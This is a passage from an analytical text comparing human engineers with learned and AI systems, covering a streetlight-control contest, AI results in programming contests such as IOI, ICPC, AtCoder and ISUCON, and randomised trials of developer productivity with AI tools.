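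### The second neighbourhood

The researchers next tested flexibility. They put the 14 sets of rules and the network into a larger neighbourhood that neither the engineers nor the network had worked with. One walker had 30 seconds to get from point 18 to point 8. At night, the walker arrived under the network's control and under engineer 12's rules. The walker never got there under any other set of rules, even when the researchers allowed more time.

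Engineer 12 had the lowest score of the eight working human solutions in the first neighbourhood. The three engineers who beat the network there all failed in the next neighbourhood. Anyone choosing rules by their first score would have picked engineer 3's, which left people in the second neighbourhood without light.

One solution that still worked in the second neighbourhood is weak evidence for a general trade-off between performance and flexibility, although the result looks like one. If exactly one of the eight working solutions had to work there, and which one was random, there would be a one-in-eight chance of it being the lowest-scoring. The network is also a counterexample, since it came fourth in the first neighbourhood and still worked in the second.

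The energy figures suggest a more specific explanation. At night in the new neighbourhood, engineer 12's lamps used 50.56 per cent of their maximum possible energy. The network's lamps used 24.44 per cent, and no other solution used more than 11.36 per cent. Generous lighting wastes energy on a familiar route, but it also gets people past places where the designer's assumptions no longer hold. Some of the low figures may result from failure, though, because a stuck walker sets off few motion sensors.

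Engineer 12's lamps were just as generous by day. Their average over the three periods was 50.52 per cent, so they must have used about as much in the two lighter periods as at night. The network's lamps used less than 1 per cent in those periods. This accounts for the difference between the night result and the result for the whole day:

| Second neighbourhood | Arrived | Trip time | Energy | Score |
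|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 12, night | 100% | 42.22% | 50.56% | 54.43 |
| Learned network, night | 100% | 61.11% | 24.44% | 53.55 |
| Engineer 12, day average | 100% | 38.14% | 50.52% | 56.90 |
| Learned network, day average | 100% | 46.29% | 8.46% | 68.83 |

Engineer 12 was slightly ahead at night, and the network's 12-point lead for the whole day came entirely from the lighter hours. A simple rule such as "if it is light, switch everything off" would have closed a good part of the gap. If engineer 12's lamps used the same amount of energy in the morning as in the late afternoon, switching them off in the morning alone would have added 6.7 points to the engineer's score. A single run in the simulator would have exposed the mistake of leaving lamps on when it was light.

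### How the weights choose the winner

The night result depends on how much the formula penalises slow trips compared with energy use. The published weights give engineer 12

$$100 - 0.6 \times 42.22 - 0.4 \times 50.56 = 54.44$$

and the network

$$100 - 0.6 \times 61.11 - 0.4 \times 24.44 = 53.56.$$

Both scores differ from the published ones by a hundredth of a point because of rounding. Engineer 12 loses 20 points for energy and 25 for slowness, while the network loses 10 for energy and 37 for slowness.

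Now let the weight on trip time be *w* and the weight on energy 1 − *w*, so that the two still add up to 1. Engineer 12's score becomes 49.44 + 8.34*w*, and the network's becomes 75.56 − 36.67*w*. The two are equal when

$$w = \frac{26.12}{45.01} \approx 0.58.$$

The researchers used 0.6, just above this. With equal weights, the network would have scored higher for the night, 57.2 to 53.6. Two towns could reasonably choose different controllers from the same two runs if one cared more about its electricity bill and the other about people getting home quickly in the dark.

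The other comparisons are less delicate:

| Comparison | The engineer leads if the trip weight is above |
|---|---|
| First neighbourhood, day average: engineer 3 and the network | 0.17 |
| Second neighbourhood, night: engineer 12 and the network | 0.58 |
| Second neighbourhood, day average: engineer 12 and the network | 0.84 |

Engineer 3 still wins in the first neighbourhood under almost any reasonable choice of weights, and the network still wins over the whole day in the second. These figures rank only the finished solutions, so they can't predict the result of a new contest under different weights. Evolution would then have favoured different networks, and the engineers might have changed their rules too, since their instructions put arrivals and trip time ahead of energy.

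All these calculations use runs in which the walker arrived, because the published scores for failed runs do not follow from the published formula. With every lamp off, the paper lists no arrivals, a trip time of 100 per cent and no energy use, which should give −60, but the listed score is −40. This is probably because *T* is defined as walking time divided by one and a half times the length of the simulation. A walker who is still out at the end then has a *T* of 66.7 per cent, which gives exactly −40. The same correction explains the night scores of 11 of the 13 engineers whose rules failed, but not those of engineers 8 and 10.

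This does not change which solutions worked, but it makes the group averages in the first neighbourhood less certain, because they include failed night runs. If the scores there have the same fault, correcting it would lower the inexperienced engineers' average further.

### Should flexibility decide the choice?

Nascimento and colleagues concluded from the second neighbourhood that if flexibility matters most, "we can safely recommend the use of machine learning". They had planned to test this statistically but dropped the test, reasoning that no engineer had beaten the network's result for the whole day.

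Some further evidence supports them. Nascimento and Lucena had already tried the network in another simulated neighbourhood, with a different map and number of streetlights, and it kept working even when they disabled some of the lights. They also loaded it onto three small physical prototypes, which behaved much like the simulated streetlights. The prototypes lit up when they detected a person or received a signal, although the researchers could not be sure that each one was receiving signals from its closest neighbour.

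But the earlier trial also makes the contest a weaker test of flexibility. Nascimento and colleagues noted in their 2023 study of contest programmers that the learned solution existed before the engineers saw the task. By then, the researchers had reason to expect that it would work elsewhere, but they had no such knowledge about any engineer's rules. The contest would have been fairer if they had chosen the second neighbourhood before running a new evolutionary search.

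The larger problem is that the network's success may have come far more from its training conditions than from machine learning itself. Training with ten walkers on varied routes, with bulbs failing around them, favors rules that work in many situations. The engineers had one walker and one route, and most of them produced rules that suited it. A network evolved on that single route might have been just as narrow, much as the flight-delay programs lost most of their improvement on the following year's flights. Engineers who could try their rules on ten routes might well have written more flexible ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the designer from the effect of varied experience because it changed both.

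The result also does not cover engineers in general, because the participants were students. A professional who designs lighting systems might have thought of broken bulbs and daylight from the start. An engineer could also visit the new district and revise the rules, and the study did not measure how long that would take.

Better-supported advice would be to prefer solutions that have already worked in varied conditions, whether engineers or machine learning produced them. Machine learning has an advantage when a good simulator exists, because a computer can try thousands of controllers on many streets with little effort. A town could also let its engineers test their rules in the same simulator before submitting them.

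The streetlight study used only one neighbourhood, so it could not show how much the number of test settings matters. A controller that strands walkers in three neighbourhoods out of ten would pass a test in one randomly chosen neighbourhood 70 per cent of the time, but it would pass in all of ten randomly chosen neighbourhoods only about 3 per cent of the time.

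## Tasks scored by machine, 2021 to 2026

Evolution could improve the streetlight network because a simulator scored every candidate automatically. Language models have a similar advantage in programming contests, where the problem statement defines exactly what a program must compute and an automatic judge runs each submission on hidden tests. Contests also provide a human baseline, since many people attempt the same problems under the same rules. In 2022 the best-known system ranked in the middle of the competitors. By August 2026 AI systems had beaten the top human in two of the world's hardest contests.

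### Many attempts and a filter

Early code models often failed on a single attempt but did much better over many. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had Codex, a language model trained on code, write 100 programs for each of about 160 problems. Nascimento and colleagues report that at least one program passed the tests on 77.5 per cent of the problems. Programming contests penalise wrong submissions in points or time, so a system that writes many programs needs a way to pick a few to submit.

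AlphaCode, which the company DeepMind introduced in February 2022, picked them in four steps:

1. The model writes a very large number of programs from the problem statement.
2. The system runs each one on the example tests printed in the statement and discards those that fail.
3. It runs the survivors on further inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs.
4. It submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

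Suppose the model writes 10,000 programs and one in 1,000 is right, which gives about ten right programs. If one wrong program in 100 happens to pass the examples, about 100 wrong programs also get through the filter. Ten submissions picked at random from these 110 would include a right one 63 per cent of the time. Grouping improves the odds because the right programs all produce the same output for every input, while the wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

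In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Yujia Li, David Choi and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. With at most ten submissions per problem, it ranked on average in the top 54.3 per cent, slightly below the middle. It needed 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Its rank also depended on how many processors wrote the programs, because slower answers earn fewer points.

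Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, compared AlphaCode's programs with human solutions to the same problems. They found that AlphaCode's programs took at least as long to run and used at least as much memory.

### GPT-4 against LeetCode programmers

A year later, Nascimento and colleagues compared GPT-4's code with that of 42 people who entered a contest on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The contest had one easy, two medium and one hard problem. GPT-4 received the original problem statements and wrote its answers in C++. The researchers classed programmers in the top 30 per cent of LeetCode's ranking as experienced and the rest as novices, although some of the novices may have been capable engineers who rarely entered contests.

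GPT-4 solved the easy problem and both medium ones, doing better than 58 per cent of the contest's 17,137 participants. However, they had a time limit, and GPT-4 sometimes needed several attempts.

The researchers then compared running speed using the same kind of t-test and the same strict significance level as in the streetlight study. Here, a positive *t* means the programmers' code was slower on average than GPT-4's.

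| Problem | GPT-4 | Fastest programmer | Experienced average | *t* (threshold) | Novice average | *t* (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47 ms | 29 ms | 55 ms | 1.64 (2.53) | 54 ms | 3.57 (2.56) |
| First medium | 53 ms | 48 ms | 84 ms | 2.00 (2.55) | 162 ms | 2.61 (2.62) |
| Second medium | 84 ms | 56 ms | 139 ms | 2.32 (2.55) | 178 ms | 4.15 (2.68) |

GPT-4's code ran faster than the average novice's on all three problems. Nascimento and colleagues counted all three as wins, but the result on the first medium problem falls just short of their own significance threshold. They found no significant advantage over experienced programmers, partly because that threshold was strict. Both medium problems would have passed the more common 5 per cent test. The fastest programmer beat GPT-4 on all three problems. GPT-4 used significantly less memory than both groups only on the second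 medium problem.

The easy problem shows how fragile these comparisons are. A player has a list of numbers and a fixed number of turns. On each turn, the player adds one number from the list to the score, and that number then goes up by 1. The best plan is to choose the largest number every turn. If the largest number is 5 and there are three turns, the score is 5 + 6 + 7 = 18. A program only has to find the largest number once and do a little arithmetic.

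GPT-4 gave two working answers, and both did more computation than this. One took 47 milliseconds and was faster than 70 per cent of LeetCode submissions, while the other took 62 milliseconds and was faster than 22 per cent. The comparison used the faster answer. With the slower one, GPT-4 would have been significantly slower than the novices. As in 2018, the t-test treated one output of a variable process as a fixed number.

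GPT-4 failed the hard problem, although the researchers had it generate more than 50 answers in several programming languages. The best answer passed 505 of 514 tests and was too slow to pass the other nine. In the sample, only experienced programmers solved this problem, and only 700 participants in the whole contest solved all four problems. GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret, because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data.

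### Past the best human contestants

AI systems took about two years to go from average to first place in the main student programming contests. These are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where secondary-school pupils compete individually, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams. OpenAI's system ranked in the 49th percentile at the IOI in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year later, only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it.

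At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, and the best human team solved eleven. GPT-5, a general model on sale at the time, solved eleven of the twelve. An experimental model solved the last one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

In August 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the new IOI problems. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The developers ran it during the event, so the answers could not have been in its training data. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes how the system was built.

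Ginsburg's results for a smaller Nemotron model help separate the effect of training from that of repeated attempts. On the 2025 IOI problems, the model scored 130 points before special training and 291 afterwards. Adding a procedure that writes varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them over several rounds raised the score to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The procedure added 177 points, slightly more than the 161 gained from training.

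AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, provided a stronger human baseline in July 2026, when it invited twelve of the world's best competitive programmers to Tokyo. OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a system in an exhibition match. In the algorithm division, where every answer must be exactly right, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and two of the problems were solved only by the system. The system made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems and needed about three hours for one of them, though it had typically finished earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour.

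Ordinary commercial models can now solve some problems that nearly every contestant in a strong field fails to solve. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), published in November by the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), describes an informal test on a Codeforces problem that was five days old. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, 109 minutes into the two-hour contest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 and a half minutes, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took three minutes longer. Both programs agreed with a slow but reliable method on 10,000 small cases, but the testers didn't submit either program to the official judge. The contestants also had to divide their time among seven problems, while the models worked on only this one.

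The same test shows how much a model's result can depend on its tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned a command to write and run a checking program instead of a solution, but it could not run the command because the testers had switched off its tools. Engineers also write checking programs when they are unsure of an idea, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

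### Contests without a perfect answer

AtCoder's heuristic contests are closer to industrial work because nobody can compute the best possible answer. In a typical problem, contestants might write a program that chooses 50 delivery orders and plans a short route to serve them. Every valid answer gets a score, and contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out.

People stayed ahead of machines for longer in contests on hard optimization problems. In May 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a regular contest (Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*). That summer an OpenAI model led for much of a ten-hour final before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. His score was about 9.5 per cent higher, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail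 Against AI in Coding Competitions*. Sakana AI later won a regular contest against 804 people, spending $1,300 on computing.

The 2026 final gave people more time: it ran over two days with a single problem, and submissions were closed overnight. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking used new inputs and counted only each contestant's last valid submission, which guarded against programs that fit only the inputs they were tuned on. The organisers also chose a problem meant to suit people.

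OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Two days were not enough for people to catch up, although the extra hours had helped the human contestant do so in 2025. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but he stressed that this was hard to predict (Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026)).

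### Building machine-learning models

Predictive models can also be scored numerically, and here too the comparison with specialists depends on how much time each side gets. Software automated much of this work for data in tables before language models could do it. In *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), Erickson, Mueller and colleagues entered an AutoML system in two past contests on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions. After four hours of training on the raw data, the system beat 99 per cent of the participants in both. It gained much of its accuracy by combining many standard models, whereas the neural architecture searches described earlier looked for new designs.

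Research engineering is broader, since it can include speeding up a training program or finding out why a model learns badly. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave seven such tasks to language-model agents and 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

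The agents could write and test ideas more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most under a short deadline. The experts made better use of additional time. These were the agents of 2024, and AtCoder's two finals suggest that a long deadline now gives people much less of an advantage than it did. But the specialist could still do better over a week and the agent over two hours, so a manager comparing them should test both over the length of a real assignment.

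A good score on a model-building task can also overstate what the agent has achieved, as it did with the flight-delay programs. AtCoder's fresh inputs reduce this problem for optimisation programs, but they come from the same generator as the old inputs, whereas next year's flights may follow different patterns from past flights.

### Making existing code faster

Running speed is easy to measure, so making an existing program faster is another natural task for a coding agent. ISUCON, a Japanese contest, gives teams eight hours to speed up a deliberately slow web service. A benchmark program then imitates the service's users for about a minute, checks the responses and awards points for each successful action.

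Before the 2026 contest, many people tried agents on past ISUCON problems and reported beating the original winners' scores in very little time (whywaita, 2026, *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, a review by one of the 2026 problem setters). This is striking because those winners were expert developers, though they worked before coding agents became widespread. But the test favored the agents, because the old problems and their solutions had been public for years and the models had probably learned from them.

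The organisers therefore designed the 2026 problem on the assumption that agents would make the code itself faster. They left out a standard fault from earlier contests, the "N+1" query, partly because agents fix it almost immediately. In this fault, a program queries the database separately for each item on a page when one request would do. The service was a photo-sharing network with servers in Asia, Europe and America, and messages between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Some of the decisive information was visible only in the server logs or in users' behaviour. Whywaita warned that an agent without the right information would optimise the wrong thing.

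The rules did not restrict AI, and 662 teams completed at least one benchmark run. The winning entry ran on its own for the full eight hours, according to *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026). Its creator had spent more than three months building the harness and testing it on earlier problems. That much preparation would make sense for a firm with many similar services to speed up, but much less sense for a firm with only one.

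*ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026), the runner-up's account, describes how an agent worked through the problem. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and started from a score of 3,628.

1. One agent read the original program and wrote a specification of about 1,000 lines. A second designed a new program from the specification without seeing the old code, so that the old design's faults would not influence it.
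2. The agents rewrote the service to keep most data in memory in every region, which removed the delay when users read something. They also built a tool to compare the new program's responses with the old one's.
3. The first benchmark run failed because users could see posts that should have been hidden. After repairs the service scored 92,537.
4. Measurements showed one server at full capacity and three nearly idle. Spreading the load and speeding up the signatures on image addresses helped raise the score to 285,574.
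5. After further changes, the final score was 475,546, about 131 times the first.

Several attempts to gain speed broke the service. In one, the agents let changes reach the other regions slightly late. The benchmark logged a user in through Asia and immediately contacted the European server, which should have replied that the user was in the wrong region. Because the login had not yet reached that server, it replied that the user was not logged in. That one wrong reply made the whole run fail. The change would have scored well on a benchmark that measured only speed.

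The people on the team mostly watched, but their questions mattered. For example, asking why one of the Asian servers was idle led to one of the next improvements. Other teams also left nearly all the code to agents but finished much lower. *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026) describes a student team that planned not to read or write any code itself and came 36th with 211,213 points. *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* (ikura-hamu, 2026) reports a score of about 127,000 for a team whose three members ran separate agents and borrowed the best ideas from each. They did this because they had noticed that agents could keep making small improvements and miss a much larger one.

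Each team competed once and chose its own tools, so these results can't separate the effects of better preparation, better questions and luck. They also include no group of experts working on the 2026 problem without AI. But they show that an agent's score on the same task can vary almost fourfold depending on how people set it up and direct it, so a firm that buys the runner-up's agent can't count on getting the same speed-up.

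### Unclear requirements, existing code and later change

Contest organisers settle most questions about what a program should do before anyone starts, but the wording of a problem can still matter. Nascimento and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 failed their hard problem partly because its statement describes removing items from a list, while a fast solution never removes any. At ISUCON, teams sent the organisers 118 questions about the rules. Some appear to have come straight from agents, which quoted the relevant rule, asked whether a planned change would break it and promised to wait for permission.

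The organisers could answer questions about the rules because they had written them. They ruled that teams could change when image addresses expire, and the runner-up used this to reuse signatures and save work. In the shop with the tax error, an agent might ask about the rule just as clearly and find that the sales and accounts departments disagree, and no contest scores the work of getting them to agree.

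Most contest problems also start from an empty file. ISUCON starts from existing code, but the runner-up's team could replace the whole program because the manual and the benchmark defined what had to stay the same. A company's customers may depend on behaviour that no manual describes. If another firm's software reads the shop's receipts, a faster program that prints the date in a different format could break that software, and the shop's own tests might not catch the fault.

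Nobody has to maintain or extend a contest program after the contest ends, either. The runner-up's instructions told the agent to put the score ahead of maintainability, which was sensible for a contest that lasted from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m.

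## Trials of engineers working with and without AI, 2022 to 2026

Most engineers use a coding system rather than compete against one as the AtCoder finalists did, and their employers want to know how much more they get done with it. Researchers have tried to measure this with randomised trials, in which chance decides which engineers, or which tasks, get AI. Any difference between the two groups in the engineers' skill or the tasks' difficulty should then be due to luck, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in the results.

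A trial of this kind includes the time an engineer spends checking the machine's work, which contests between engineers and machines leave out. Suppose an engineer can correct the shop's tax calculation by hand in 40 minutes. With an agent, she might spend five minutes describing the fault, five waiting and 15 checking, and the trial would record 25 minutes. If she then needed half an hour to repair the agent's version, it would record 55. The trial can't show who would win a contest, because a machine that fails on its own may still save an engineer an hour.

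Trials of engineers working with and without AI also provide evidence about whether AI can replace engineers on a task. If an engineer can use AI as much or as little as she likes, and the AI can do the whole task, she should need little more time than it takes to write the instructions and check the result.

### From a small exercise to ordinary work

Sida Peng and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers with Copilot finished their task in 55.8 per cent less time than those without it. At that speed, a programmer can do about 2.3 times as many such tasks in an hour (1/0.442), so some later papers understate the result when they describe it as a 55.8 per cent rise in productivity.

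The task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript that passed automatic tests the programmers could see. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that most software work is unlike this, and that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. They also cite a trial inside a company by Paradis and colleagues, in which AI cut the time taken by 21 per cent, again on a task the researchers had set.

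Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments on the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the gain as concentrated among junior developers, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code well.

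The 26 per cent is an average over all three experiments, and it is higher than the estimates for Microsoft (12.9 to 21.8 per cent more weekly pull requests) and Accenture (7.5 to 8.7 per cent). The number of pull requests can also rise without any more work being done, as Becker and colleagues point out, for example when a developer splits one change into three.

### Slower in code they knew well

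Becker and colleagues work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and they designed their 2025 trial to use real work while fixing the tasks in advance. It ran as follows:

1. Each developer listed real issues from their own open-source project, such as bugs and requested features. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue.
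3. The developer did the work. If AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time spent.

The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 issues of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

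On raw averages, the issues with AI took 34 per cent longer. But the coin flips had put slightly harder issues in that group, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the developers' own forecasts. In outline, they fitted

$$\log(\text{time}) = a + b \times \text{AI} + c \times \log(\text{forecast}),$$

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The effect on time is then $e^b - 1$, which came to 19 per cent more, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent more. The direction is therefore better established than the size.

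Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9 per cent of their time and waiting took 4 per cent. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.

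Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five: the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to the developers' unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was larger on issues that developers knew better. These comparisons divide an already small sample, so they only suggest possible causes.

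There was little sign that inexperience with the tools caused the slowdown. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Hundreds of hours of practice might still have helped, but this is difficult to test. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one of the researchers pointed out that developers with that much practice might have become worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more useful even if it had not improved.

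Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that, despite the slowdown, agents working alone could often write the core code for such issues on several of the same projects. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A developer who has to fix these problems to a strict reviewer's standard may save no time by starting from the agent's version.

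When the developers could use AI, they also wrote 47 per cent more lines of code relative to the forecast length of the task, so a study that measured output in lines would have reported a gain.

### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per cent. Outside forecasters were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

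These developers forecast how long issues would take reasonably well, with correlations between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for issues done with AI and 0.59 for those done without. But they misjudged the difference in time between working with AI and working without it. Daily work gives little chance to correct this mistake because nobody does the same issue both ways. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

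People now report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could review public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

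Subtracting the 2025 error of about 40 percentage points from these answers would be wrong, because the tools, the people and the questions had all changed. The sample is also weak, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

The same pattern appears across the wider literature. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, though a typical paper used about five. From the papers that studied productivity explicitly, they classified 167 results by direction:

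| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| What researchers measured objectively | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The rest were mixed. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with "the tool improved my productivity" may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse, and the answer doesn't show which. Many papers also contributed several results, and the perceptions and measurements often came from different people doing different work. The table therefore doesn't show how far a typical developer overestimates AI, but it is a good reason to check which kind of evidence supports a claim.

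### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) describes the problems METR ran into.

Returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include a small slowdown, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than either estimate because of problems at each stage of the trial.

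More developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, so those who expected it to help them most didn't join the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One left out issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

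**Finishing tasks.** Some developers were less likely to complete a task once the coin flip had ruled out AI. One completed none of them.

Working time is hard to measure when a developer starts an agent, works on something unrelated for half an hour, and comes back. Counting the whole half hour makes AI look slow, but leaving it all out misses any time the developer spent attending to the agent.

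Trials can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that it speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 per cent. If she withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the remaining eight falls from 16 hours to 14, so the measured saving is 12.5 per cent. If she withholds all four, the measured saving is zero. Adding participants would not correct this, because they would withhold the same sort of task.

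In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst writing as TFD tried to judge how large the bias might be. TFD estimated a time saving of 6 per cent over all the published data, 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who benefited most. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the estimated saving would be about 20 per cent. TFD chose assumptions that leaned towards a large effect, but the calculation included nothing close to the 90 per cent saved when a task falls from 20 hours to two. Nobody knows how many such tasks the developers held back.

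The change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster is therefore some evidence that the tools had improved, but a poor measure of how much. The new developers' estimated saving was the smaller of the two, which is a little surprising because their projects included smaller and younger ones, where the 2025 findings suggest that AI helps more. With intervals this wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

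### Measuring without an AI-free group

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. Dividing this estimate by the time the person spent actively using the tool gave a time-savings factor of between 1.5 and 13.

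METR treats these numbers as loose upper limits. The records cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, and the language model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's. Some of the work would not have been done without Claude Code. In a sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47 per cent of the estimated hours. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's randomised trials, which timed issues one after another, could miss the benefit of running agents in parallel.

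Another approach is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot METR published in November 2026, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. No participant worked without AI or chose the task, which removed the main reasons engineers decline to join such trials or hold tasks back from them. But the pilot compares only the two models, so it doesn't show how engineers using either one compare with engineers working without AI.

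Estimates from inside AI companies are harder to assess. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming each line was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the 47 per cent increase in lines of code in METR's 2025 trial is a reason to doubt his assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

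### More pull requests at Microsoft

The largest recent study of individual output, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), was not randomised. It followed Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026 as they began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that an engineer directs by typing commands. The researchers used the records of colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests engineers using one in the second week of January would have merged without it. Those engineers merged 24 per cent more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent.

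When the analysis was rerun as if the tools had arrived the previous October, the estimated effect was −1.1 per cent, close to the zero it should have been. The real gain also lasted. It was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. The check can't rule out every other explanation, such as that engineers who began in January may have had a busy spring ahead of them.

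Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 per cent more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50 per cent more in weeks with five or more days. This is weaker evidence of cause, because an engineer with many easy changes to make has more reason to open the tool and will also merge more. Copilot CLI was associated with a gain of 24.9 per cent and Claude Code with a gain of 11.4 per cent. These figures are a poor basis for choosing between the tools, because the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and engineers were not randomly assigned to a tool.

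All these engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24 per cent is an estimate of what command-line agents added to existing AI tools, not of the difference between AI and no AI.

It also counts pull requests, which can rise much faster than the value of an engineer's work. METR (2026) gives an example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her original day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so she is 33 per cent faster at it. Her new day's work would once have taken 12 hours, which makes her 50 per cent faster at that. If the value of her day is

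$$\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}},$$

it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41 per cent. Her pull requests have doubled.

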